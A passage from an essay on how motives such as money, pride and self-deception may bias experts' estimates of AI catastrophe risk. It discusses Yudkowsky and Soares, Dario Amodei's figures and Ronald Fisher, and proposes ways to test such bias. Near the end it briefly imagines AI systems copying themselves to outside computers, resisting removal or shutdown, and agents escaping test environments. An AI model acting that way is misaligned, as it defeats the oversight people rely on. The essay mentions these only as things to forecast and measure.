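Money and attention can also make people play down a danger, and wounded pride can make them deny it, as Turing thought. The same calculation applies in reverse. Suppose half of the experts would dismiss the danger regardless of the facts. A dismissal from an unbiased expert would lower the listener's estimate from 10% to about 3%, but a dismissal from someone in this mixed group would lower it only to about 7%. A warning from the group would still multiply the odds by 4, because only the experts who respond to the facts give warnings. This is why a tobacco executive is more convincing when he says that cigarettes kill than when he says that they don't.

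Yudkowsky and Soares examine the motives of AI builders in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to their book. They ask why anyone would build a superintelligence if it will kill them too. The cynical answer is that engineers stay for the huge salary and the respect of important people, because another company will build it anyway and resigning would hardly change the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is partly true but too neat.

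Yudkowsky and Soares give more weight to ordinary self-deception. People who start companies tend to be optimists, and people who talk about catastrophe at work every day get used to it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares note that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. They suspect many developers accept the arguments in the abstract without feeling that their own friends could die. They also think people who truly understood the danger did not start AI companies, which would leave the field to those who had persuaded themselves that all would be well.

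Much of this explains what people do rather than what they believe. Amodei doesn't deny the danger, so his motives can explain only his decision to keep building. But Yudkowsky and Soares also use psychology to argue that figures like his are too low, and that argument depends on the independent case for danger they make in their book. Their historical examples can't replace that case. They list scientists who harmed themselves through recklessness or delusion, such as the rocket pioneer Max Valier, but it would be easy to list others who ignored nervous critics and came to no harm. They say that some of their psychology is guesswork and conclude that the developers' exact motives don't matter.

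One of their examples is Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a smoker. In the 1960s, people cited his findings before Congress to argue that the evidence didn't necessarily show that cigarettes cause lung cancer, because a gene might cause both the cancer and the taste for tobacco. Fisher had an obvious motive for wanting this to be true, but the suggestion was reasonable and researchers could investigate it. The Nazis were among the early supporters of the case against tobacco, but neither their support nor Fisher's smoking was evidence about what smoke does to lungs.

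### Turning a motive into evidence

Ng's explanation and that of Yudkowsky and Soares can both apply to the same person. Ng might suspect that the head of an AI company says 25% because danger makes the product sound powerful, while Yudkowsky and Soares might suspect that he says only 25% to avoid frightening people. Both pressures are plausible, so a listener who knows about them can't tell whether to adjust the figure up or down. Vavova argues more generally that people can't correct for a biasing influence unless they know how it has affected them.

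Wounded pride has the same problem, since it could produce either fear or denial. Someone who learns that an expert feels humiliated by AI can trust the expert's estimate less, but doesn't know whether it is too high or too low.

Either explanation would have real support if researchers showed that risk estimates change with the motive when the evidence about AI stays the same. If an AI company scheduled a share sale for its staff, researchers could collect anonymous risk estimates shortly before and after it. If money had been keeping the estimates down, they should rise among employees who sold all their shares and hardly move among those who kept theirs. To test Ng's account, researchers could ask people for private estimates just before they speak publicly about AI, and compare these with what they tell the audience. A large gap would suggest that some speakers were performing. If private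 estimates later rose only among speakers whose warnings had won applause, that would support his account of how alarm grows.

The opposite test is to change the evidence and see whether the estimates change too. Experts could write down in advance which results would raise or lower their estimates by half, such as a reliable method of making AI systems accept shutdown, or an AI that copied itself to outside computers and resisted removal. If an expert's estimate stayed the same whatever happened, she would be like the stuck thermometer. That would be a good reason to stop relying on her, even if nobody knew whether the cause was pride, money or stubbornness.

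The calculation depends on how often an expert warns when there is no danger, and a track record would be better evidence of that than a motive. Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction, but experts can make predictions about smaller things, such as whether the next generation of AI agents will break out of a test environment within a year. If someone has predicted forty such escapes and three have happened, her next prediction of one deserves little weight, even if her motives are good.
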